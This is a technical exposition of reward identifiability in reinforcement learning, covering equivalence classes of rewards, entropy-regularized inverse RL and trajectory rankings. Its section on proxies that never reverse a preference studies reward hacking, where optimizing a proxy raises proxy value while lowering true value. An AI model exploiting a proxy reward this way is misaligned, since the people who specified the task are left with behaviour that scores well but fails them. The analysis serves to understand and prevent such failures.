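Skalse and Abate complete their proof with a similar dimension count instead of the argument from advantages. The rewards that give every policy the same J as R₁ include all those that redistribution and shaping can produce from R₁ when the average potential at the start is zero. In the example with 18 entries, both sets have 14 dimensions, so they are the same set. Allowing J to shift by a constant adds the fifteenth dimension.

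### A test using advantages

Shaping and redistribution leave A* unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by c. Rewards that give the same order therefore have proportional advantages, A₂* = cA₁* with c > 0. Conversely, if A₂* = cA₁* with c > 0, then cR₁ and R₂ have the same optimal advantage function, so shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other, and R₁ and R₂ give the same order. We can therefore test whether two rewards rank all policies alike by finding the optimal values under each and checking whether the advantages differ only by a positive factor.

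For example, (3, 2, 0) has advantages (0, −1, −3) and (7, 5, 1) has advantages (0, −2, −6), so the two rewards give the same order. (3, 1, 0) has advantages (0, −2, −3), so it gives a different order. The two rewards in the two-state example also fail the test.

If two rewards have proportional advantages, those advantages are zero for the same actions, so policy-order equivalence implies optimal-policy equivalence. This holds even in states that an optimal policy never visits, although that policy's J does not depend on what it does there. The test also shows that the start distribution doesn't affect whether two rewards agree, as long as all states remain reachable, because A* does not depend on it. The start distribution can still change the order itself. Under R₁ in the two-state example, "always stay" is one of the best policies if the agent always starts in s₂, but not if it may start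 in either state.

Under this test, any deviation from proportionality, however small, counts as disagreement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards that is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A designer who replaces the true reward with a simpler proxy may be willing to lose some distinctions, as long as the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' with

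J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

and unhackable otherwise. Unhackable rewards may differ about ties, because one reward can rank two policies equally while the other separates them. The relation is symmetric but not transitive, since a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat optimization as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy value, and they assume nothing about which policies it passes through. If two rewards are unhackable, no step that raises the proxy value can lower the true value. They want to exclude reward hacking, in which a policy does well under the proxy and badly under the true reward. They cite an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

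Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses a preference between two combinations of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much. Treating rooms of different value as equal can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and the bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5.

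These comparisons are all between deterministic policies. Even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing otherwise is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so it is the better policy under the true reward but the worse one under the proxy.

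The one-decision example behaves the same way. Let (3, 2, 0) be the true reward and (3, 3, 0) the proxy. Among deterministic policies, the proxy turns one strict preference into a tie and reverses none. But a policy that mixes the first and third actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 is worth 2.1 under both rewards, while the second action is worth 2 under the true reward and 3 under the proxy. An agent that switches from the mix to the second action gains 0.9 under the proxy and loses 0.1 under the true reward.

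Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set also rank its policies in the same order. This holds because J₁ and J₂ are linear in the occupancy measure. Unless they increase in exactly the same direction, there is a direction in which J₁ rises and J₂ falls. A small enough step in that direction stays inside the open set, and the policies at its two ends are a reversed pair. The set of all policies contains an open set, so over all policies a proxy must be trivial, agree with the true reward completely, or reverse some preference.

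Considering only policies that a good learning algorithm would reach does not avoid the problem. For any ε > 0, the policies within ε of the optimal value contain an open set, and so do the policies that take some action in each state with at least a given probability below 1. For example, a policy that takes the first action 99% of the time and the third action 1% of the time has value 2.97 under both rewards. Switching to the second action raises the value by 0.03 under the proxy, so both policies are nearly optimal under the proxy, but it lowers the value by 0.97 under the true reward.

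With finitely many policies, such as all deterministic ones, proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent can be unhackable. We can find one by changing the true reward gradually. If we start from (3, 2, 0) and raise the second action's reward, the order of the three deterministic policies stays the same until that reward reaches 3, where the first two policies tie. The resulting reward, (3, 3, 0), is unhackable with respect to (3, 2, 0). When we include all policies, raising the second action's reward from 2 to 2.01 already reverses its comparison with a mix of the first and third actions that is worth 2.004.

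The general proof follows a path from R₁ to −R₁ that avoids all trivial rewards, and stops where a strict preference first becomes a tie. The proof works if the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, because the path can then go around the trivial rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues state the theorem for any finite set that contains two policies with different occupancy measures, but this assumption is too weak. If there are only two policies, a non-trivial reward must rank them either as R₁ does or in the opposite order.

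They also study simplifications, which are proxies that keep every existing tie, add at least one new one, and never reverse a preference. Because J is linear, ties restrict which simplifications are possible. Let d be the number of independent directions among the differences between occupancy measures, and t the number among the differences between tied policies. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when d − t is at least 2. For the deterministic policies in the one-decision example, d = 2. The reward (3, 2, 0) has no ties, so t = 0, and it has the simplifications (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0). The reward (3, 3, 0) has t = 1, and its only simplification is the trivial one, which makes all three policies equal. The published condition counts independent occupancy measures instead of independent differences, which gives 3 instead of 2 and wrongly implies that (3, 3, 0) has a non-trivial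 simplification.

If an infinite set of policies contains no open set, a proxy may or may not reverse the true reward's ranking of some policies. The proxy (3, 0, 0) reverses no rankings if the only policies are "always take the first action" and mixes of the second and third. If the policies are instead "always take the second action" and mixes of the first and third, the even mix of the first and third scores higher than the second action under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

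How much these results should worry a designer depends on how likely the reversals are in practice. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a complex policy with low proxy value and high true value as a failure. An agent is unlikely to find such a policy while optimizing the proxy. Their example is a robot that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small losses, or weighting each reversal by the chance that training will encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and failure occurs when optimizing the proxy breaks this correlation and yields less true reward than the base policy does.

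### Orders that no reward produces

Every reward function gives an order of policies, but not every order comes from a reward function. In the two-state environment, with a uniform start and γ = 0.5, the polytope has only two dimensions but four deterministic policies. The value of any three of them therefore determines the fourth. If we compute the occupancy measures, we find that

J(go from s₁, stay in s₂) + J(stay in s₁, go from s₂) = 1.5 J(always stay) + 0.5 J(always go)

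for every reward. There are 24 ways to order four policies without ties, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues found by computation that rewards can produce only 12 of them. The equation explains why. It excludes the eight orders in which both policies on one side rank above both policies on the other. It excludes four more because "always stay" has three times as much weight as "always go".

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can express with a reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state, known as a Markov reward. They consider tasks of three kinds:

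- A set of acceptable policies, which should all be better than the rest.
- A partial order on policies, which specifies some comparisons and may leave others open.
- A partial order on trajectories of a fixed length.

The policies in these tasks are deterministic. The authors show that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, a designer might accept only the policies that use each action in exactly one of two states. In the two-state environment, these are the two policies on the left of the equation. Their average value equals a weighted average of the values of the other two policies, so they cannot both be better than the other two. The same problem arises for trajectories that visit each state once. The two good trajectories together contain the same state-action pairs as the two bad ones, at the same times, so the good pair and the bad pair have the same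 total return.

Whether a reward function can separate the acceptable policies from the rest can depend on whether the acceptable ones have to tie. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except "always go". If the other three must all be optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so "always go" is optimal too. If they only have to be better than "always go", a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for going is enough. The acceptable policies are then worth 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and "always go" is worth 0.

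Because J is linear in the occupancy measure, each comparison that a designer specifies is a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues use this to give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward by linear programming or show that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and the series must pass through one of those neighbours. If the designer may use only finitely many reward values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist.

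They also tested random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

Richer objectives can express some tasks that scalar Markov rewards cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of four policies that Markov rewards cannot produce. Reward machines can produce it because they let the reward depend on a summary of past events.

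Stochastic policies add further orders that no Markov reward can express. In the one-decision example, the value of the uniformly random policy is the average of the three deterministic values, so it can never exceed all three. A designer who wants the agent to act as randomly as possible therefore has to add a separate term for randomness to J.

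## Having the same entropy-regularized policy

An optimal expert reveals which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are, reveals more, because its choices depend on how much worse each action is. Two rewards are soft-policy equivalent if they lead such an agent to the same policy at the same temperature α > 0, which sets how random its choices are.

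The standard models of such an agent use the softmax function, which gives each number q in a list a probability proportional to exp(q/α). In the one-decision example with α = 1, the rewards (3, 2, 0) have exponentials of about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Adding 5 to every reward multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Doubling the rewards to (6, 4, 0) changes the probabilities to about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The original and doubled rewards therefore are not soft-policy equivalent, even though they rank all policies in the same order.

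### Two kinds of random agent

The Boltzmann-rational policy applies the softmax to the optimal advantage function:

π(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(A*(s,a')/α)

This agent evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, although it will in fact keep choosing at random.

The entropy-regularized policy, also called the maximum-causal-entropy policy, takes future randomness into account. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log|A|, if all actions are equally likely. The agent receives α times the entropy as a bonus at every step, so it maximizes

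J_α(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(Sₜ,Aₜ,Sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|Sₜ)))]

The bonus stops when the episode ends, so terminal states still have value zero. The optimal policy for this objective follows from the soft Bellman equation:

Q_α(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV_α(S')], with V_α(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_α(s,a)/α)

The policy is π_α(a|s) = exp((Q_α(s,a) − V_α(s))/α), the softmax of Q_α. The Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum with a smooth version, α log Σ exp(·/α).

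To see why the best choice is a softmax, consider an agent that picks probabilities p for actions with values q. Let m be the softmax of q and v = α log Σ exp(q/α), so that q = v + α log m for each action. Then

Σ p q + α H(p) = v − α Σ p log(p/m)

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to m, written KL(p‖m). It is zero if p = m and positive otherwise, so p = m is the unique best choice and its value is v. For (3, 2, 0) at α = 1, the softmax policy has an average reward of 2.64 and a bonus of 0.71, for a total of 3.35, compared with 3 for always taking the first action.

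The two models agree when there is only one decision to make. In the two-state environment with reward R₁, where staying in s₂ pays 1 and everything else pays 0, they differ:

| Action | A* | Boltzmann-rational, α = 1 | Entropy-regularized, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁ | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.414 |
| Go from s₁ | 0 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Stay in s₂ | 0 | 0.818 | 0.794 |
| Go from s₂ | −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.206 |

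The entropy-regularized agent has a weaker preference for s₂. Under V*, s₂ is worth 1 more than s₁, but the soft values are 2.46 for s₂ and 1.76 for s₁, a difference of 0.70. The difference is smaller because the agent sometimes leaves s₂ by chance and earns a larger entropy bonus in s₁, where its action probabilities are more even.

Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized agents can act differently even when all rewards are equal. Suppose that every reward is zero, and that one action ends the episode while another leads to a state with two actions, both of which end it. The Boltzmann-rational agent takes each of the first two actions half the time. For the entropy-regularized agent, the second action is worth more because it leads to another choice, which has an entropy bonus of α log 2. If γ = 0.5, this agent takes the second action with probability √2/(1+√2), or about 0.59, at every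 temperature, so unequal action probabilities do not always imply unequal rewards.

### What the policy reveals about the reward

Suppose an observer knows the environment, the temperature and an expert's entropy-regularized policy π. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the policy gives Q_α(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V_α(s). If we write r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S')] for the average reward and substitute r(s,a) + γE[V_α(S')] for Q_α(s,a), we get the recovery formula:

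r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V_α(s) − γE[V_α(S')]

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V_α. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy gives no information about V_α. For any policy π that takes every action with positive probability and any function v of states, exactly one average reward has π as its entropy-regularized policy and v as its soft value function, and we get it by substituting v for V_α in the formula.

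To prove this, define r by the formula with v in place of V_α. Then r(s,a) + γE[v(S')] = α log π(a|s) + v(s). Applying α log Σ exp(·/α) to the right-hand side gives v(s) + α log Σ π(a|s), which is v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. It is the only solution, by the same argument as for the ordinary Bellman equation, because the smooth maximum, like the ordinary one, never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Hence v = V_α, and the resulting policy is π. Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, using Jensen's inequality in the states where the gap between two candidate solutions is largest and smallest.

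We can now compare two rewards that have the same policy. When we subtract one recovery formula from the other, the term α log π cancels, leaving

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)

where Φ is the first reward's soft value function minus the second's. This is potential shaping, and any remaining difference between R₁ and R₂ averages to zero over successor states, which is successor redistribution. Conversely, neither change affects the policy. Redistribution leaves r unchanged, and shaping lowers Q_α(s,a) and V_α(s) by the same amount, Φ(s). An entropy-regularized policy therefore determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and scaling is not allowed.

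Skalse and colleagues prove this theorem and show that the Boltzmann-rational policy has the same classes. For that policy, the proof takes one line. The best actions in each state have an advantage of zero, so

A*(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − α max log π(a'|s)

where the maximum is over actions a'. The policy and A* therefore determine each other, so they have the same classes.

Two rewards are therefore soft-policy equivalent exactly when A₁* = A₂*. Policy-order equivalence is strictly coarser, since it requires only A₂* = cA₁* for some c > 0. The temperature doesn't appear in the condition A₁* = A₂*, so two rewards that share an entropy-regularized policy at one temperature share one at every temperature. The same condition applies to both models, even though their policies differ.

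An observer can recover A* from the entropy-regularized policy by treating the logarithms of its probabilities as a reward and computing the optimal advantages under that reward. In the two-state example, the logarithms are −0.88, −0.53, −0.23 and −1.58, in the order of the table. They differ from the values of A*, but they are the reward with v = 0 in the same class as R₁, and the optimal advantages under this reward are −0.5, 0, 0 and −1.5, as under R₁.

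Under the reward α log π, every state has the same soft value, zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. Any entropy-regularized policy could therefore come from an agent that considers only its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning. They also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward on state-action pairs has nk entries, and the policy gives n(k−1) independent numbers, so n remain free, one for the value of each state.

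The recovery formula also shows that the entropy-regularized model fits any policy that takes every action with positive probability, whatever the discount. The Boltzmann-rational model also fits any such policy, since the observer can choose a reward with the required A*. An observer therefore can't determine from choice frequencies in a single environment which of the two models is right, or whether either is.

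Demonstrations of such a policy cover more states and actions than those of an optimal expert, because the agent sometimes takes every action and so eventually visits every state it can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that observing trajectories instead of the policy itself adds ambiguity only about the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach.

### Derivation: an unknown temperature

An observer may know that an expert chooses by softmax but not know the temperature. Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by c > 0 multiplies Q_α and V_α by c, so the policy doesn't change. For example, action values (3, 2, 0) at temperature 1 and (6, 4, 0) at temperature 2 both give action probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

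If R₁ at temperature α₁ and R₂ at temperature α₂ give the same policy, then R₁/α₁ and R₂/α₂ give that policy at temperature 1, so A₁*/α₁ = A₂*/α₂. The advantages are proportional, and the rewards rank all policies in the same order. Conversely, if A₂* = cA₁* for some c > 0, then R₂ at temperature cα gives the same policy as R₁ at temperature α. If the temperature is unknown, soft-policy equivalence is therefore the same as policy-order equivalence.

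Assuming the wrong temperature then does no harm if the learned reward is used only to rank policies. It matters if someone adds the reward to another quantity, such as a cost in money, because the wrong temperature changes the learned reward's weight in the sum. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that behaviour does not separately identify the scale of the reward and the temperature, so they set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in those units.

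### Derivation: one optimum fixes the regularized ranking

If two rewards have the same entropy-regularized policy, the difference in J_α between any two policies is the same under both rewards, so both rank all policies in the same order by J_α. Without entropy regularization, two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently.

To see this, shape the reward with Φ = V_α. By the recovery formula, the average reward becomes α log π_α(a|s), and the regularized value of every policy falls by E[V_α(S₀)], which is J_α(π_α). In each visit to state s, a policy π now collects an average reward of α Σ π(a|s) log π_α(a|s) and a bonus of −α Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Together these are −α KL(π(·|s)‖π_α(·|s)), so

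J_α(π) = J_α(π_α) − α Σ d^π(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_α(·|s))

where d^π(s) is the discounted expected number of visits to s. Apart from the constant J_α(π_α), the right-hand side depends on the reward only through π_α. Conversely, two rewards that rank all policies alike by J_α must have the same best policy. Soft-policy equivalence is therefore the same as agreement on the regularized ranking. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this identity for episodes of fixed length, in which an expert's shortfall is α times the divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories.

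The difference from ordinary optimal policies comes from the shape of the objective. J is linear in the occupancy measure, so it has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, and many different slopes put the maximum at the same corner. The entropy bonus makes the objective curved and puts its maximum inside the polytope, so any change in the slope that affects the ranking moves the maximum.

Scaling the reward also changes the regularized ranking. Under (3, 2, 0) at α = 1, an even mix of the first and third actions has J_α = 1.5 + log 2 ≈ 2.19, and always taking the second action has J_α = 2. Under (6, 4, 0), the values are about 3.69 and 4, so the order reverses. The ordinary J ranks the second action above the mix under both rewards.

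### Derivation: a temperature near zero

Since entropy lies between 0 and log|A|, V_α(s) is at least V*(s) and exceeds it by at most α log|A|/(1−γ). Q_α − V_α therefore approaches A* as α goes to zero. A suboptimal action with advantage −δ has probability at most a constant times exp(−δ/α), which goes to zero. An optimal action has probability at least |A|^(−1/(1−γ)) at every temperature. So in the limit, the policy gives positive probability to all the optimal actions and no others.

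*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes the limiting policy as uniform over the best actions. This holds for a single decision, but not in the example with zero rewards, where the probability stays at 0.59. In general, the limit is the optimal policy with the most discounted entropy. At any temperature, π_α must have at least as much entropy as every optimal policy, because an optimal policy earns at least as much reward and would have a higher J_α if it also had more entropy. The reward affects which optimal policy has the most entropy only through the sets of optimal actions, so soft-policy equivalence becomes optimal-policy equivalence in the limit.

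At any positive temperature, the exact probabilities still determine A*, but a finite number of demonstrations may not. For (3, 2, 0) at α = 0.1, the second action has a probability of about 0.00005 and the third about 10⁻¹³. An observer who watches 10,000 choices will probably see only the first action and learn nothing about which of the other two is better. At a very high temperature, the probabilities are nearly equal, and small errors in estimating them lead to large errors in the reward. At α = 100, all three probabilities lie between 0.327 and 0.338. The recovery formula multiplies log π by α, so a 1% error in a probability becomes an error of about 1 in the reward, which is as large as the difference between the rewards of the first two actions.

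### Choosing one reward from the class

Some uses need a single reward rather than a class. A normalization is an extra condition that only one average reward in the class satisfies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers conditions of the form

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state s

where the observer chooses the weights μ(a|s), which sum to 1 in each state, and the numbers g(s). If μ puts all its weight on one action, called the anchor action, the condition fixes that action's reward. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

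Only one reward in the class meets such a condition. If we insert the recovery formula, the condition becomes

v(s) = g(s) − α Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γE[v(S')]

with the next state drawn by following μ. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the policy μ with a known reward, so it has exactly one solution v. The calculation needs only an estimate of the policy, which is a classification problem, and the evaluation of one fixed policy, for which there are standard regression methods.

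Different normalizations can lead to rewards that look very different. In the two-state example, the observer sees the entropy-regularized policy for R₁ at α = 1 and may arrive at any of these:

| Choice of representative | Stay in s₁ | Go from s₁ | Stay in s₂ | Go from s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities (v = 0) | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −1.58 |
| Going pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
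| Rewards sum to 0 in each state | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

All four have the same A*. The second row is R₁, which the observer recovers only because going really has reward 0. An observer who assumes that staying has reward 0 will conclude that the expert likes travelling to s₂ and dislikes leaving it, when the expert actually likes being there. The expert's behaviour is consistent with both descriptions, so the normalization has to come from knowledge of the task. In medicine, for example, average outcomes under current treatment could supply g, with μ equal to the observed treatment policy.

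Any row can be used to compare policies in the same environment, because shaping preserves differences in policy value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that the log-probabilities can serve as the reward if the only goal is to compare policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to construct confidence intervals for differences in policy value without first deciding which reward is true.

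More data can replace an assumption. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the two-state environment, two discount factors are enough. Any potential that shifts the reward while keeping it consistent with both policies must be equal in the two states, so it changes the reward only by a constant.

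### The same model in econometrics

Economists studied this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the agent sees a private shock for each action before each decision, adds the shock to the action's value, and takes the action with the highest total. Its choices look random to an observer who doesn't see the shocks, but the agent doesn't value randomness. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this agent has the same Q-function and policy as an entropy-regularized agent at temperature 1. The two agents therefore can't be distinguished from any record of states and actions.

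The entropy bonus corresponds to the average shock the agent receives from the actions it takes. An action's shock is larger on average when the agent takes that action, because a large shock makes the agent more likely to take it. When the agent takes action a, the shock averages −log π(a|s), and averaging this over the agent's choices gives the entropy. For (3, 2, 0), the average shock is 0.35 when the agent takes the first action and 3.35 when it takes the third, which it takes only if the shock makes up for the lower reward. Whichever action the agent takes, reward and shock together average 3.35, the soft value computed above.

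Kang presents Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 identification result as the classical one in this literature and associates it with the anchor-action assumption. Economists often choose an option such as doing nothing as the anchor and set its reward to zero. The temperature corresponds to the scale of the shocks, so researchers in both fields usually set it to 1.

### Infinite state spaces and fixed horizons

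Belomestny and colleagues prove that the recovery formula also describes all compatible rewards when the states form a continuous space, with any square-integrable function in place of v. They weight states by how often the expert visits them in the long run, and the policies may differ on a set of states with total weight zero. The reward can therefore also change on any such set, such as a single state in a continuous space. They select one reward by least squares with the same weighting, and say that this picks a representative of the class and does not remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend identifiability results to infinite state and action spaces for episodes of fixed length.

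In an episode of T steps, the reward, policy and value function may all depend on the time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, work with the formula for this case at temperature 1:

r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(S')], with v_T = 0

The class is now larger because there is a free number for every state at every time step. But if the observer knows that the reward doesn't change during the episode, the class can be much smaller. Suppose two rewards that don't change over time give the same policy, and let d(s,a) be their difference. In the last step there is no future, so d can depend only on the state. One step earlier, the policies match only if the expected value of d in the next state doesn't depend on the action. In the two-state environment, staying and going lead to different states, so d must be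 equal in both. A two-step episode is therefore enough to determine the reward there up to a constant.

Shehab and colleagues use weaker assumptions of this kind to choose among the compatible rewards. Their first method finds a reward that changes as few times as possible during the episode. Starting from the last step, it extends an interval backwards for as long as a single constant reward can account for the policy, then begins a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Their second method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible by approximately minimizing the rank of a matrix. These assumptions may not hold for the true reward. If the true reward changes at every step but another reward with fewer changes gives the same policy, the first method will return the one with fewer changes.

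## Ranking trajectories in the same order

So far we have compared rewards by the policies they favour. A person judging an agent usually sees something more concrete, such as recordings of two attempts at a task, and says which went better. Developers use such judgements to train language models. Two rewards are trajectory-order equivalent if they rank such attempts, or trajectories, in the same order, meaning that G₁(ξ) < G₁(ξ') exactly when G₂(ξ) < G₂(ξ') for all trajectories ξ and ξ' that can occur.

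A policy's value is the average return of its trajectories, weighted by their probability. A ranking of trajectories gives the order of their returns but not the differences between them, which also affect the average.

### What people compare

A transition is impossible if it has probability zero, and unreachable if no sequence of possible transitions from a start state contains it. In this section, a trajectory begins in a start state and contains only possible transitions. A fragment is a finite run of possible transitions that may begin in any state. It may have length zero, in which case its return is 0.

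Comparisons of trajectories or fragments can take three forms:

- In a bare ranking, the person always picks the one with the higher return.
- In a noisy choice, the person picks at random but favours the higher return.
- In a ranking of lotteries, the person compares probability distributions over trajectories by their expected return.

Designers can also describe a task by ranking trajectories. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that should reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

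### Same ranking, different policies

In the one-decision example, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) rank the three trajectories in the same order, although we saw earlier that they rank some stochastic policies differently. They also have the same optimal policy, but when the environment is random, two reward functions that rank trajectories in the same order may have different optimal policies.

Suppose one action tosses a fair coin and pays 10 or 0, while another pays 4 for sure. The coin toss pays 5 on average, so it is the better action. If the sure payment rises to 6, the coin toss becomes the worse action. The three trajectories have the same order in both cases, with 10 first, the sure payment second and 0 last. An observer therefore cannot work out which action is better from error-free comparisons between outcomes, however many there are. The observer needs to know whether the sure payment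 is more or less than halfway between the other two payments.

Two reward functions can agree about policies and still order trajectories differently. Suppose an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and makes one decision. The actions give rewards of 3, 2 and 0 in the first state and 1 and 0 in the second. Adding 5 to both rewards in the second state is potential shaping with Φ = −5 there, so it preserves the entropy-regularized policy. It also raises every policy's value by 2.5, which preserves the ranking of policies. But the trajectory that had reward 1 now has reward 6, so it ranks above the trajectory with reward 3 instead of below it.

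Shaping preserves the order of policies because they all have the same start-state distribution, whereas two trajectories may start in different states. More generally, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping preserves the order of all trajectory distributions if and only if they share a start-state distribution.

Successor redistribution can reverse the order of trajectories even with one start state. In the earlier example, redistribution changes the second action's reward from 2 to either 5 or −1, so a trajectory whose reward becomes 5 now ranks above the one whose reward is 3.

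### Derivation: deterministic environments

If every action has a certain result, the ranking of trajectories does determine the optimal actions in every reachable state. Let ζ be a path of n steps from a start state to a state s, and let ξ and ξ' be two ways to continue from s. The return of the whole trajectory is

G(ζ followed by ξ) = G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ)

and the same holds for ξ'. The shared beginning adds the same amount to both, so the ranking of the two whole trajectories is also the ranking of the two continuations. In a deterministic environment, V*(s) is the return of the best continuation from s, and an action is optimal exactly when some best continuation begins with it. Two rewards with the same trajectory ranking therefore have the same optimal actions wherever the agent can go.

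The argument fails for the coin toss because the agent can't choose a continuation there, only a distribution over continuations.

Even in deterministic environments, the trajectory order doesn't determine the order of the other policies, as (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) show. With several start states, the ranking of deterministic policies can change too. Suppose two start states are equally likely and each has two actions, with returns of 5 and 2 in the first state and 4 and 0 in the second. Taking the better action only in the first state gives 5 + 0 = 5 over the two states, and taking it only in the second gives 2 + 4 = 6. If the 5 becomes 9, the four trajectories keep their order, but the totals become 9 and 6, which reverses the ranking of the two policies.

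If a deterministic environment also has only one start state, policy-order equivalence implies trajectory-order equivalence, because redistribution can then change rewards only on impossible transitions and shaping lowers every return by the same number, Φ(s₀). In these environments, reward functions with the same entropy-regularized policy also have the same policy ranking, those with the same policy ranking have the same trajectory ranking, and those with the same trajectory ranking have the same optimal actions in all reachable states.

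### What exact returns determine

To see how much a comparison of trajectories leaves undetermined about the reward, we start with an observer who knows the exact return of every trajectory, for instance from a numerical score for each episode. We need two more ways to change a reward. A mask of a set of transitions replaces their rewards with arbitrary numbers and leaves all other rewards unchanged. Shaping is k-initial if its potential equals k in every start state.

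Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions give every trajectory the same return exactly when they differ only by zero-initial shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. These changes preserve returns because shaping lowers each return by Φ(s₀), which is zero here, and no trajectory contains an unreachable transition. The converse follows from a more general result about returns that differ by a constant.

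Suppose that G'(ξ) = G(ξ) − k for every trajectory. Take a reachable state s, a path ζ of n steps to s and a continuation ξ. Splitting each return into path and continuation, as above, gives

G(ξ) − G'(ξ) = (k − G(ζ) + G'(ζ)) / γⁿ

The right-hand side does not depend on ξ, so the two returns differ by the same amount for every continuation from s. Call this amount Φ(s). If ξ begins with the transition (s,a,s'), its return is R(s,a,s') plus γ times the return from s', and likewise under R'. Subtracting gives Φ(s) = R(s,a,s') − R'(s,a,s') + γΦ(s'), or

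R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

which is shaping. In a start state the path can be empty, so Φ = k there. Returns that differ by a constant k therefore come from k-initial shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions, and exact returns are the case k = 0.

The observer can't determine when the agent earned the reward. With γ = 0.5, a trajectory with rewards of 3 and then 4 has a return of 5. Shaping with Φ = 2 in the middle state changes the rewards to 4 and 2, but the return is still 5.

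Fragments remove this ambiguity because a single transition is a fragment whose return is its reward. The returns of all fragments therefore determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones.

### Noisy choices

The usual model of a noisy choice is the Boltzmann model, which applies the softmax function from the previous section to two returns. A person who compares ξ₁ and ξ₂ picks ξ₁ with probability

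p = exp(G(ξ₁)/α) / (exp(G(ξ₁)/α) + exp(G(ξ₂)/α))

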